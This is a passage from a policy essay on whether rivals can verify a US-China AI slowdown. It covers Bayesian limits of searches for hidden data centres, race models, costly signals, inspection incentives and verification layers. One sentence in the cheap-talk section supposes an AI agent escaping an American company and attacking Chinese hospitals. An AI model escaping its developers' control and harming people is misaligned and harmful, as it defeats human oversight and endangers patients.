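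AI develops so quickly that every delay in the table looks long. Even South Africa, which was trying to help, needed about two years to satisfy inspectors, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead. Evidence as good as the Strasbourg letters would also go out of date much faster. A letter showing a German physicist struggling with his reactor in August 1944 could rule out a German bomb for the rest of the war, because the missing factories would have taken years to build. But if a Chinese laboratory was struggling with a training run last August, a message showing this might reveal very little about what the laboratory could do by the following spring, particularly if it had since obtained more chips or copied a better method.

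## Hidden projects and what it means to find none

A rival could publish weaker models, buy fewer chips and appear to obey a strict limit on training while it continued advanced work in a covert project, a large AI development effort that a state hides from outsiders. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for years after signing a ban. A government therefore has to look for a covert project before it concludes that a threat has lapsed. If it finds none, it may still have missed one.

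### How much a failed search proves

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on two numbers. Call the probability of a hidden project before the search *p*, and call the chance that the search would find an existing project its catch rate, *c*. If there is no project, and we leave false alarms aside, the search is bound to find nothing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a project exists despite the failed search:

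*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden project, and a search that catches 90% of such projects finds none. The chance that a project exists and the search misses it is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, and the chance that there is no project is 0.8. The probability of a hidden project after the search is therefore 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If the search catches only 30% of such projects, the probability falls only to about 15%.

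| Probability before the search | After a failed search that catches 30% | That catches 60% | That catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

The initial estimate still matters after a good search finds nothing. Someone who first thought a hidden project was 50% likely would now put the chance at 9%, which is still higher than the 5% estimate of a colleague who never looked.

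Repeating a weak search helps only if the new attempt could catch what the last one missed. If three independent searches each had a 30% chance of detecting a hidden project and all found nothing, the official's estimate that one exists would fall from 20% to about 8%. Three studies of the same satellite images would leave the estimate near 15%, because the later studies would probably miss a site for the same reason the first did.

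Officials rarely know the catch rate. They could estimate it by having analysts search a region where someone else knows the location of every data centre, then counting how many they find. But this test overstates the catch rate because it includes only known sites, and probably none that a government tried to hide. An official who hears that a search "found nothing" should ask what it would have found and what evidence supports that answer.

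### How small a site outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could enforce an international limit on AI computing, and at what facility size their methods would begin to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a data centre nobody is hiding is mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents.

| Size of site | Approximate power | How visible it is if nobody hides it |
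|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Detectable |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign |

Cooling is the main limit on how large a site can be without attracting notice. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that would look odd on any other building of its size, while a 1 MW site can use the kind found on hospitals and hotels. The limit is higher if a state deliberately hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

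The figure of 10,000 is based on one public test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 MW and missed all four that drew less. Four misses are very little evidence for a detection limit, and recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a country the size of China. Intelligence agencies, however, have better images than the public, as well as informants and intercepted messages. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number depends on a single analysis and that agencies may do better.

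FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about size and deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100e. At that scale, analysts can usually identify large halls, substations and rows of backup generators, and follow construction from month to month. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities and show none of these signs.

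Satellites are also poor at showing what is inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. FAS accepts that no satellite can see a chip, but considers the images good enough to roughly estimate capacity and check what companies announce. In its two case studies, of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match the official account.

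Electricity records have much the same limit as satellites. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, which most buildings do not, but a small one is hard to pick out among other steady users. The records also belong to utilities, which in a rival's country answer to the government that would be hiding the project.

False alarms become a problem as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. If analysts screened 20,000 innocent sites with a method that wrongly flagged one in a hundred, they would have 200 false leads to investigate. Some would stay unexplained for months, and a suspicious official could treat any of them as the missing project.

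The limits also assume that a project sits in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication between chips to make enforcement harder, because a project could then spread the same computing power over smaller sites. Ruling out one large building does not rule out several small ones, though each extra site is another chance for someone to notice the project or talk about it.

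### Chips with an owner but no address

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public search located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The second share is much larger because sales figures and company accounts can show that a cloud company bought a million chips without showing which of its buildings they went to. Locating the chips requires matching a particular building with permits, company documents and photographs.

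Using 15% as a catch rate in the formula would be a mistake. Epoch AI looked only for facilities large and visible enough to check in public sources, so a more thorough search would find more. FAS also describes the effort as tracking construction in the United States, so the results are better evidence of how well Beijing could find American data centres than of how well Washington could find Chinese ones.

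Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound may be far too high, because unaccounted chips need not be in one place or under one owner. They probably include many of the chips smuggled into China, and a good share of those may be serving ordinary customers. The bound may also be too low, because a government could take over a well-known company's chips and every table would still list them as the company's.

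Analysts sometimes know where a data centre will be built but not how it will get its chips. The Decoder reported that Bloomberg had found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The project documents did not show how the developers would get them. Anyone who relied on sales records would have missed these sites, even though they were never hidden.

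A covert project may not need a hidden building. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos. In one, the "black box", the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. The developer could train it in a data centre that is already publicly known. A search for secret buildings would have no chance of catching such a project, however good the satellites were. Finding it would require evidence of how known chips are being used, or a person who had used the model.

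China has the same difficulty with the United States. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that Chinese analysts could not test Mythos themselves, so they would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

### How much could escape a deal

The best-known estimate of how much computing a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, describes a joint Chinese and American slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

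The forecasters estimate with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. With today's world total of about 20 million H100e, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. In the scenario, the total grows to about 200 million by the start of 2029, and the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

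The range assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the agreement competently. It covers what China could have set aside by the time the agreement begins, and doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both countries would also control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect.

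No such agreement exists, so the estimate is not an upper bound on what China could be hiding now. An official who argued that China can have hidden at most 1.4% of the world's computing would be assuming controls that nobody has put in place.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and wrote parts of the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the range. In his account, a hidden project with that much computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. The longer a project takes, the more chances outsiders have to find it. If they had a 10% chance each year, a figure invented for illustration, a ten-year project would have about a 35% chance of staying secret throughout, compared with 81% for a two-year project.

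The decade depends on how quickly AI methods improve. Plan A lets the number of licensed chips grow but holds back progress in algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but can't copy chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that researchers who can still publish freely might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which would make a small group unlikely to discover such an algorithm. Neither offered conclusive evidence. If the first commenter is right, counting chips will eventually stop being useful, whatever the catch rate.

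Plan A also requires AI research to be open to the public, which helps each side watch the other but helps any covert project too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes a passage from the scenario that acknowledges this. In the passage, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, which is described as "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

The same critique questions the word "unambiguous". The warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree, rather than from radar showing a missile in the air. A government that would act only on unambiguous evidence could have good reason to suspect a hidden project and still do nothing. If it acted on weaker evidence, it would allow less diversion but make more false accusations. The forecasters say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they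 remain very uncertain, so the range is better treated as a starting point for argument than as a measured limit.

### What size of hidden project would matter

The people who draft AI agreements disagree widely about how much computing is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would forbid training runs above a fixed number of calculations. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24, and the two most permissive set it at 10^27, a thousand times higher. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the strictest limit in about three days and the most permissive in eight years. 100,000 H100s would reach the most permissive limit in about ten months. Whether a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s is an emergency or a minor breach depends on which of these proposals is closest to the truth.

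The rival premise depends on how a hidden project compares with the leader. ChinaTalk's comparison implies that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would have about 8% of that, and one of 10,000 would have less than 1%. While the leader keeps advancing, a project that small will probably fall further behind each year.

If the leader stops, though, a hidden project needs less computing to catch up as methods improve. According to RAND, the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Suppose methods keep improving at that rate after the leader stops, and every improvement leaks to the hidden project, which adds no chips. After *T* months, the project can match the leader's capability if it has at least 2^(−*T*/8) times the leader's computing.

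| Length of the leader's halt | Share of the leader's computing needed | Equivalent if the leader has 1.2 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 424,000 H100e |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 150,000 H100e |
| 4 years | 1.6% | 19,000 H100e |
| 6 years | 0.2% | 2,300 H100e |

For a halt of one or two years, which is about the delay Amodei wants, the hidden project would have to be larger than 100,000 H100e. That is above the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten say concealment cannot be ruled out, so a good search should have a fair chance of finding it. By the fourth year, a site within that range would be enough. By the sixth, the site could be small enough that outsiders might overlook it even if nobody were hiding it. A search that finds nothing can therefore support a short slowdown much better than a long one.

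The table is pessimistic in one way, because methods would probably improve more slowly without a leader to copy. If the required computing halved every sixteen months instead, the hidden project would still need 35% of the leader's computing after two years. The leader's computing has also grown since 2025, which raises every figure in the last column. The project would also only have drawn level with the leader, so it would need more time or more chips if the feared capability lies beyond what the leader has today.

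The table is too reassuring in another respect. Lohn warns that China may want to steal model weights, algorithms and the practical know-how of training. A project that stole the leader's weights could match its present capability at once without any training, and would need only enough chips to run the model. Searching for large data centres doesn't protect against this, so a leader that wants to slow down has to guard its own models as carefully as it watches the rival's data centres.

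Large sites are easier to find than small ones, so a failed search shifts the remaining risk toward small projects. An official might start by giving a large hidden project a 5% chance and a small one a 15% chance. If a search that would catch 90% of large projects and 30% of small ones finds nothing, the chance of a large project falls to about 0.5% and the chance of a small one to 11.5%. The total is still 12%, but nearly all of that is the chance of a project too small to threaten a leader who stops for a year.

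Only projects large enough to matter should count towards *q*, the probability that the threat is live. Suppose an official concludes from the visible evidence that China's known laboratories have only a 10% chance of being a live threat, and independently puts the chance of a hidden project of that size at 20%. Together these make *q* equal to 28%, just above the 25% threshold in Case 1. A search that finds nothing lowers *q* to 23% if it would have caught 30% of such projects, and to 12% if it would have caught 90%. Even the weaker search changes the decision here, but only because the official was already close to the threshold.

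The two chances may not be independent, because a state that moved its best researchers into a secret laboratory would make its known laboratories look weaker. The calculation has little practical effect for China in late 2026, since its known laboratories alone keep *q* high. Hidden projects start to matter to the decision once the visible ones seem to have stopped.

### The Beijing military site

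In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster names a place where China might hide an AGI program. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and was giving his personal opinion. Beijing Military City is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in the southwest of the capital, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon. According to *Financial Times* reporting he cites, it shows signs of underground construction. Webster thinks it is probably a fortified command centre but could also hold a large data centre for training AGI. It has the space and security, and a single large campus suits training better than scattered sites.

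He also writes that his preliminary review, which he describes as non-specialist, found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that if the Communist Party were committed to a covert AGI program, it would of course try to conceal the evidence.

The evidence about the site shows only that it could hold a data centre. One would expect space and guards at either a data centre or a command post, so their presence is little evidence for one over the other. It could still help an agency that already suspects a covert project decide where to look.

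Webster's suggestion could be tested, because a data centre on that scale has needs that a command post does not. A site of 100,000 H100e would draw about 100 MW around the clock and have to shed the heat. It would also need chip deliveries and, on site, engineers who know how to train large models. Before looking, an agency could write down which of these signs it expected to see and how likely each would be without a data centre.

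Suppose the agency starts with a 5% probability that the data centre exists. It estimates a 70% chance of finding clear signs if the data centre exists and a 5% chance if it does not, since a military base may have large generators for other reasons. If it finds signs, the probability that the data centre exists rises to 42%. If it finds none, the probability falls to 1.6%. The agency would find signs about 8% of the time, and the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original 5%.

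The average of the probabilities after each possible search result, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting probability. Finding nothing therefore cannot raise the probability unless finding something would lower it, and nobody thinks that a new 100 MW substation would make a secret data centre less likely. An official who says that the silence around Beijing Military City is itself suspicious is making a logical error, whatever the facts about China. Good concealment can at most bring the catch rate close to zero, in which case a failed search leaves the probability almost unchanged at 5%.

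Webster does not claim that the lack of evidence supports him. His remark about concealment and his admission that he is not a specialist in finding data centres are both fair reasons to give that lack of evidence little weight. A trained analyst with good images would be more likely to find a hidden project, although underground construction would reduce the chance for anyone who relied on images alone. The danger is that other people might use the remark about concealment to explain away every possible negative result. The suspicion could then no longer be tested, and it should carry no more weight in a decision about racing than it did before anyone looked.

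The military procurement records that McFaul and Bresnick studied count only slightly against Webster's idea. An army with a stronger model of its own would have less need to buy commercial ones, but a secret program might share its work with almost no one.

The United States has many large, guarded military sites with room to build, and an analyst in Beijing could write the same essay about any of them. If both governments treated such sites as likely homes for secret AGI programs until somebody proved otherwise, neither could ever convince the other that it had stopped, even if both had.

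## Why rivals conceal, bluff or admit inspectors

The leaders of a country that may be hiding an AI project know that foreign analysts are looking for one. They decide which models to release, which sites to guard and what to announce, so they choose part of the evidence those analysts rely on.

A government with a strong program may hide it, because a visible success could lead its rival to speed up, cut off its chips or attack. A government with a weak program may exaggerate it to deter an enemy, and a struggling company may do the same to attract investors. A government that has stopped its program may want everyone to know but have no way to prove it. Any of these might refuse inspectors, so a refusal by itself is weak evidence of which kind of rival it is.

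### Cheap talk and costly signals

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Zhipu's stated wish to make its next model "fully self-training" is an example. A laboratory close to that goal might announce it, but so might one that was falling behind and needed money. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing could reasonably believe a warning from Washington, because Washington would gain nothing from a false alarm.

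A costly signal is an action that is worth taking for one kind of rival but not for another. Suppose any laboratory would give up as much as three months of progress to be thought restrained. If a step would delay a restrained laboratory by one month and a racing laboratory by five, only the restrained one will take it, so observers can tell them apart. If it would delay the racing laboratory by only two months, both will take it and observers will learn nothing. A sacrifice is therefore informative only if it is larger for a rival that is pretending to be restrained.

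Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is close to a credible signal that it isn't racing, since a delay hurts a company more if it is trying to finish first. But a racing company might also accept a six-week delay to fix its security. Outsiders also cannot watch pretraining, so an analyst in Beijing has only Anthropic's word for the delay until the model arrives late, and even then the lateness could have another cause.

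### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

One might expect two rivals to be safer if each knew exactly how capable the other was. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this is often false. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
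- Each team chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins for certain.
- Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which happens with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

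The table below assumes two teams and a *µ* of 1.5. If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an equal chance of winning. Cutting precautions by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). At an enmity of 1, *s* is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. The formulas for the other cases give the rest of the table.

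| What each team knows | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

A weak team that learns its own capability becomes reckless, because it can win only by taking risks. If teams also learn each other's capability, a leader becomes reckless too when its rival is close behind. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead in capability, because if it took more, a follower that took none would pass it.

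The averages in the table don't show how much the risk depends on the size of that lead. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, telling both teams about each other raises the average risk from 60% to 90%. At a lead of 0.5, it leaves the risk unchanged. At a lead of 1, it lowers the risk from about 38% to zero, because the leader knows it can take every precaution without losing. In this model, then, a government has no reason to avoid learning that its rival has stalled, since a stalled rival is far behind or soon will be.

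The 90% figure depends on the higher-scoring team always winning, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a chance of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on a number *m* they call decisiveness. A team ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. With a difference of 0.5, the stronger team wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

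In the main illustration, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters more, a closely matched rival gains less by cutting corners. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, an assumption that fits AI better than supposing only the winner's can.

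Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds predictably on an existing one, as frontier AI models mostly do. But if Bauschard is right that a slightly better AI model does not bring any larger victory, *m* is low. Neither model of the race lets a team leave, or watch its rival and then change its mind, so both are more useful for deciding whether to publish capability estimates during a race than for deciding whether to end one.

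Bluffing can backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev boasted about his missiles hoping the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. The Americans could not check the boast, feared it was true and built faster. A Chinese laboratory that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could have the same effect on Washington.

### Deliberate ambiguity

A weak state may prefer to hide how weak it is. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large power facing a small one that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. The large power's leader may be a dove, who would not attack; a hawk, who would attack regardless; or an opportunist, who would attack if the small power proved to be unarmed. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who in the model never make mistakes.

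If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to attack by opportunists and has a strong reason to arm. That reason is weaker if it can refuse inspections, because doubt about its weapons gives it some protection. Ambiguity can therefore leave both countries better off, although some opportunists will mistakenly attack a small power that is armed. A small power that has weapons may also hide them, because if it revealed them, the large power might take it for a "crazy" type that could share them with terrorists.

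The large power can send either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. Neither message directly changes either side's payoffs, but both affect what the small power does. The tough message leads the small power to admit inspectors, and also makes it more likely to arm, because it knows inspectors will expose any weakness.

All of this depends on the large power being unable to promise to leave an unarmed country alone. China might similarly worry that if inspectors established that its AI program had stalled, Washington would tighten export controls or take a harder line over Taiwan. But ambiguity prevents proliferation only if it makes the small power less likely to build. Chinese companies build frontier models largely to sell them, and would continue even if ambiguity protected China completely. When the small power is about as likely to invest either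 way, opportunists are better off with disclosure, so the case for tolerating ambiguity is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### Why even a restrained rival may refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. In their theory, a deal requires monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring side gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

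In simplified form, a state will comply only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would then lose, is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating. If it would gain 2 by cheating and lose 5 if caught, monitoring must catch at least 40% of violations. If satellites catch 20% and inspectors would catch 80%, only inspectors would catch enough to deter cheating. But if the inspectors also learn where the state's defences are weakest, the other side may do better by breaking the deal and attacking.

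Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam, whether or not there was anything to find. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that time limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

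AI developers have a lot to lose from inspection. A Chinese inspector who read an American company's training code could take home methods that took years of experiments to develop. That would shorten the American lead, and the slowdown might then use up the rest. Chinese officials would not want Americans near computers that serve the military or the security police. They would also worry about their smuggled chips, because inspectors who recorded serial numbers could help American prosecutors find the suppliers. So even if China had stopped all frontier training, it would still have good reason to keep inspectors out, unless an agreement included an amnesty for chips already in the country.

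### Checking a laboratory without learning its secrets

Confidential verification is meant to reduce this conflict by letting inspectors check a narrow question, such as whether a company trained a model larger than an agreement allows, without seeing the model, its data or its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

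| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the work the company declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar quantities, to check that the declared work accounts for the total | A cheat could design code and data to fool the check |
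| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Sensors could let inspectors detect undeclared work without seeing the model. A company would declare every large job its chips had run. A small computing cluster that both governments had secured would rerun randomly chosen pieces of those jobs and report only whether the results matched. Power meters would then show how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared jobs accounted for 60 days of full operation and the meters indicated 100, the company would have to explain the other 40 days' worth of work.

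Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on what staff are willing to reveal, so a loyal or frightened workforce could defeat both. If those two always failed at the same time, all six layers would miss a violation about 3% of the time. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has tested the full system.

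Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the other three checks until engineers solve many problems, including how to build tamper-proof enclosures and detect code that imitates honest training. The checks also cannot establish that the rule is a good one. A company could stay below a limit on training computation and still build something dangerous with a better method.

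*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume, for example, that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that methods improve quickly. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate detecting computing emergencies a "maybe" after the same five years, and say detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to check. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

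Five years is about ten times ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead. The technical layers therefore cannot support a slowdown that begins soon. Governments that wanted a slowdown in 2027 would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and their own spies, and perhaps on simple power meters that a determined cheat could fool.

### How inspection makes silence informative

Inspectors who can enter a building, read its meters and question its staff would probably notice a large training run, so finding no sign of one is strong evidence that none took place there. But they can check only the sites they know about, so an agreement would still need a search for hidden data centres. Staff who moved between declared and secret sites might reveal some of them.

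A restrained rival can also distinguish itself from one that is still racing by agreeing to inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state that had stopped racing would accept confidential inspection with probability 0.7, and a state still racing with probability 0.05. An official who initially put the probability that the rival was still racing at 0.8 would lower it to 0.22 if the rival accepted and raise it to 0.93 if the rival refused.

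Now suppose that the inspection would expose military secrets and smuggled chips, so that a state that had stopped would accept with a probability of only 0.1. Acceptance would lower the official's estimate to 0.67, and refusal would raise it only to 0.81. If a government demands unlimited access and treats refusal as proof of racing, almost every rival will fail the test. When inspection is safer for the inspected side, outsiders can learn more from either answer, even before any inspector arrives.

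Refusing to cooperate is harder to excuse after a state has signed an agreement, because it can no longer easily claim that the terms it accepted are too intrusive. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could also define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, or presume that a state that won't cooperate is breaking the substantive rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

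The two governments have begun to talk about AI but not, at least publicly, about inspecting each other. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a planned channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

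In November, Bessent said that the governments had established the dialogue and were still setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met later that month. Trump's claim after that meeting that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" is weak evidence of an agreement until one of the governments publishes terms that the other can check.

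The public results so far are a forum, an incident channel that was still being built in mid-November, and an intention to compare testing methods. The announced aims do not include a limit on training or a right to inspect. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

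The incident channel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it will reveal little about how fast either country is advancing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Until they do, if Beijing heard nothing for months, it couldn't tell whether American laboratories had become careful or were just not required to report incidents to Washington. Shared testing methods would be more useful for judging a rival's progress, because both sides could score released models the same way and would have one less reason to dispute the size of the gap.

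### What Beijing could observe

If American companies slowed down, Chinese analysts would have some advantages in confirming it that American analysts lack when they study China. The largest American technology companies publish audited accounts, so a sharp fall in spending on data centres or a wave of cancelled chip orders would be hard to hide. American employees also change jobs often and talk to reporters. A year without leaks about a secret training run would therefore be better evidence of a slowdown in the United States than in China, where fewer people would dare to talk. The absence of leaks would be weaker evidence about a classified government project, since the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret from most of its own workers.

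Customers might also notice a slowdown in training. Companies that stopped large training runs would have spare chips and could offer lower prices, faster answers and higher usage limits. New data centres would allow the same improvements, so Chinese analysts would have to compare these improvements with how much computing capacity the companies had added.

A law that capped training would be stronger evidence than a company's promise, particularly if a court had fined someone for breaking it. To be convincing, the law would have to apply to every frontier AI developer in America and cover more than pretraining. A company could stop building larger models and still use its existing ones to find better methods, which would let it move much faster when the pause ended. Beijing would therefore want to know how much computing power American companies were using for their own research.

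Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in each company could help, but Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators Americans chose. It would need some say in selecting them, or equipment its own engineers had checked.

When the United States talks about slowing AI development while tightening its limits on chip exports, a Chinese official can easily agree with the *Global Times* that the aim is to preserve a monopoly. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the current export bans. The United States could then allow sales for hospitals and factories without supplying a frontier training run, and Chinese officials would have one less reason to see a slowdown as a trick.

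American companies could most convincingly show that they had slowed down by moving their largest training clusters to customer work, monitored by meters that Chinese engineers had examined. A company that was still racing would lose its main means of training for as long as the meters ran, while one that had really slowed down would lose much less.

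## Who has to prove that the threat has passed

Better monitoring may take years to build, and until then most evidence about a rival's AI program will be inconclusive. Governments still have to act on it, so they need a rule for what to do when neither side of the argument can prove its case.

The burden of proof provides that rule. The party that bears it loses if the evidence does not meet the standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before one may act on it. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor bears the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a country kept that standard but made defendants prove their innocence, many people whom juries now acquit would go to prison on the same evidence.

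### The same evidence, opposite answers

Suppose Chinese models have been falling further behind for eighteen months, and an official who began with an 80% probability of a live threat now puts it at 50%. Suppose also that the standard of proof is 75%, a figure people sometimes attach to the legal phrase "clear and convincing evidence". Neither side can meet that standard, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, even if they agree about every fact. The country slows down if those who want to race must prove that the threat is live, and keeps racing if those who want to slow down must prove that the threat has lapsed.

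With a standard of *t*, the burden decides the outcome whenever the probability of a live threat lies between 1 − *t* and *t*.

| Standard | Probabilities at which the burden decides |
|---|---|
| More likely than not | Only 50% |
| 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 95% | 5% to 95% |

When the standard of proof is stricter, there are more cases where neither side can meet it, and the outcome then depends on which side had the burden of proof. Someone who demands near-certain proof about China without saying who has to supply it has therefore left most of the policy unspecified.

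### If the racing side must prove the threat

The case for placing the burden on the racing side runs as follows.

1. Racing adds to the risk of a catastrophe for people who never agreed to that risk.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people without their agreement owes them a justification.
3. The justification offered is that a worse rival would otherwise get there first.
4. A claim that lacks adequate evidence cannot justify the risk.

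It follows that the racing side must slow down if the evidence about the rival is inconclusive.

But slowing down also exposes people to a risk they did not agree to, that a hostile government will have more powerful AI than their own. One can answer that a government that races would help cause the catastrophe, while one that slows down would only fail to prevent what its rival does. This difference matters a good deal between strangers, but less between a government and the citizens it has a duty to protect.

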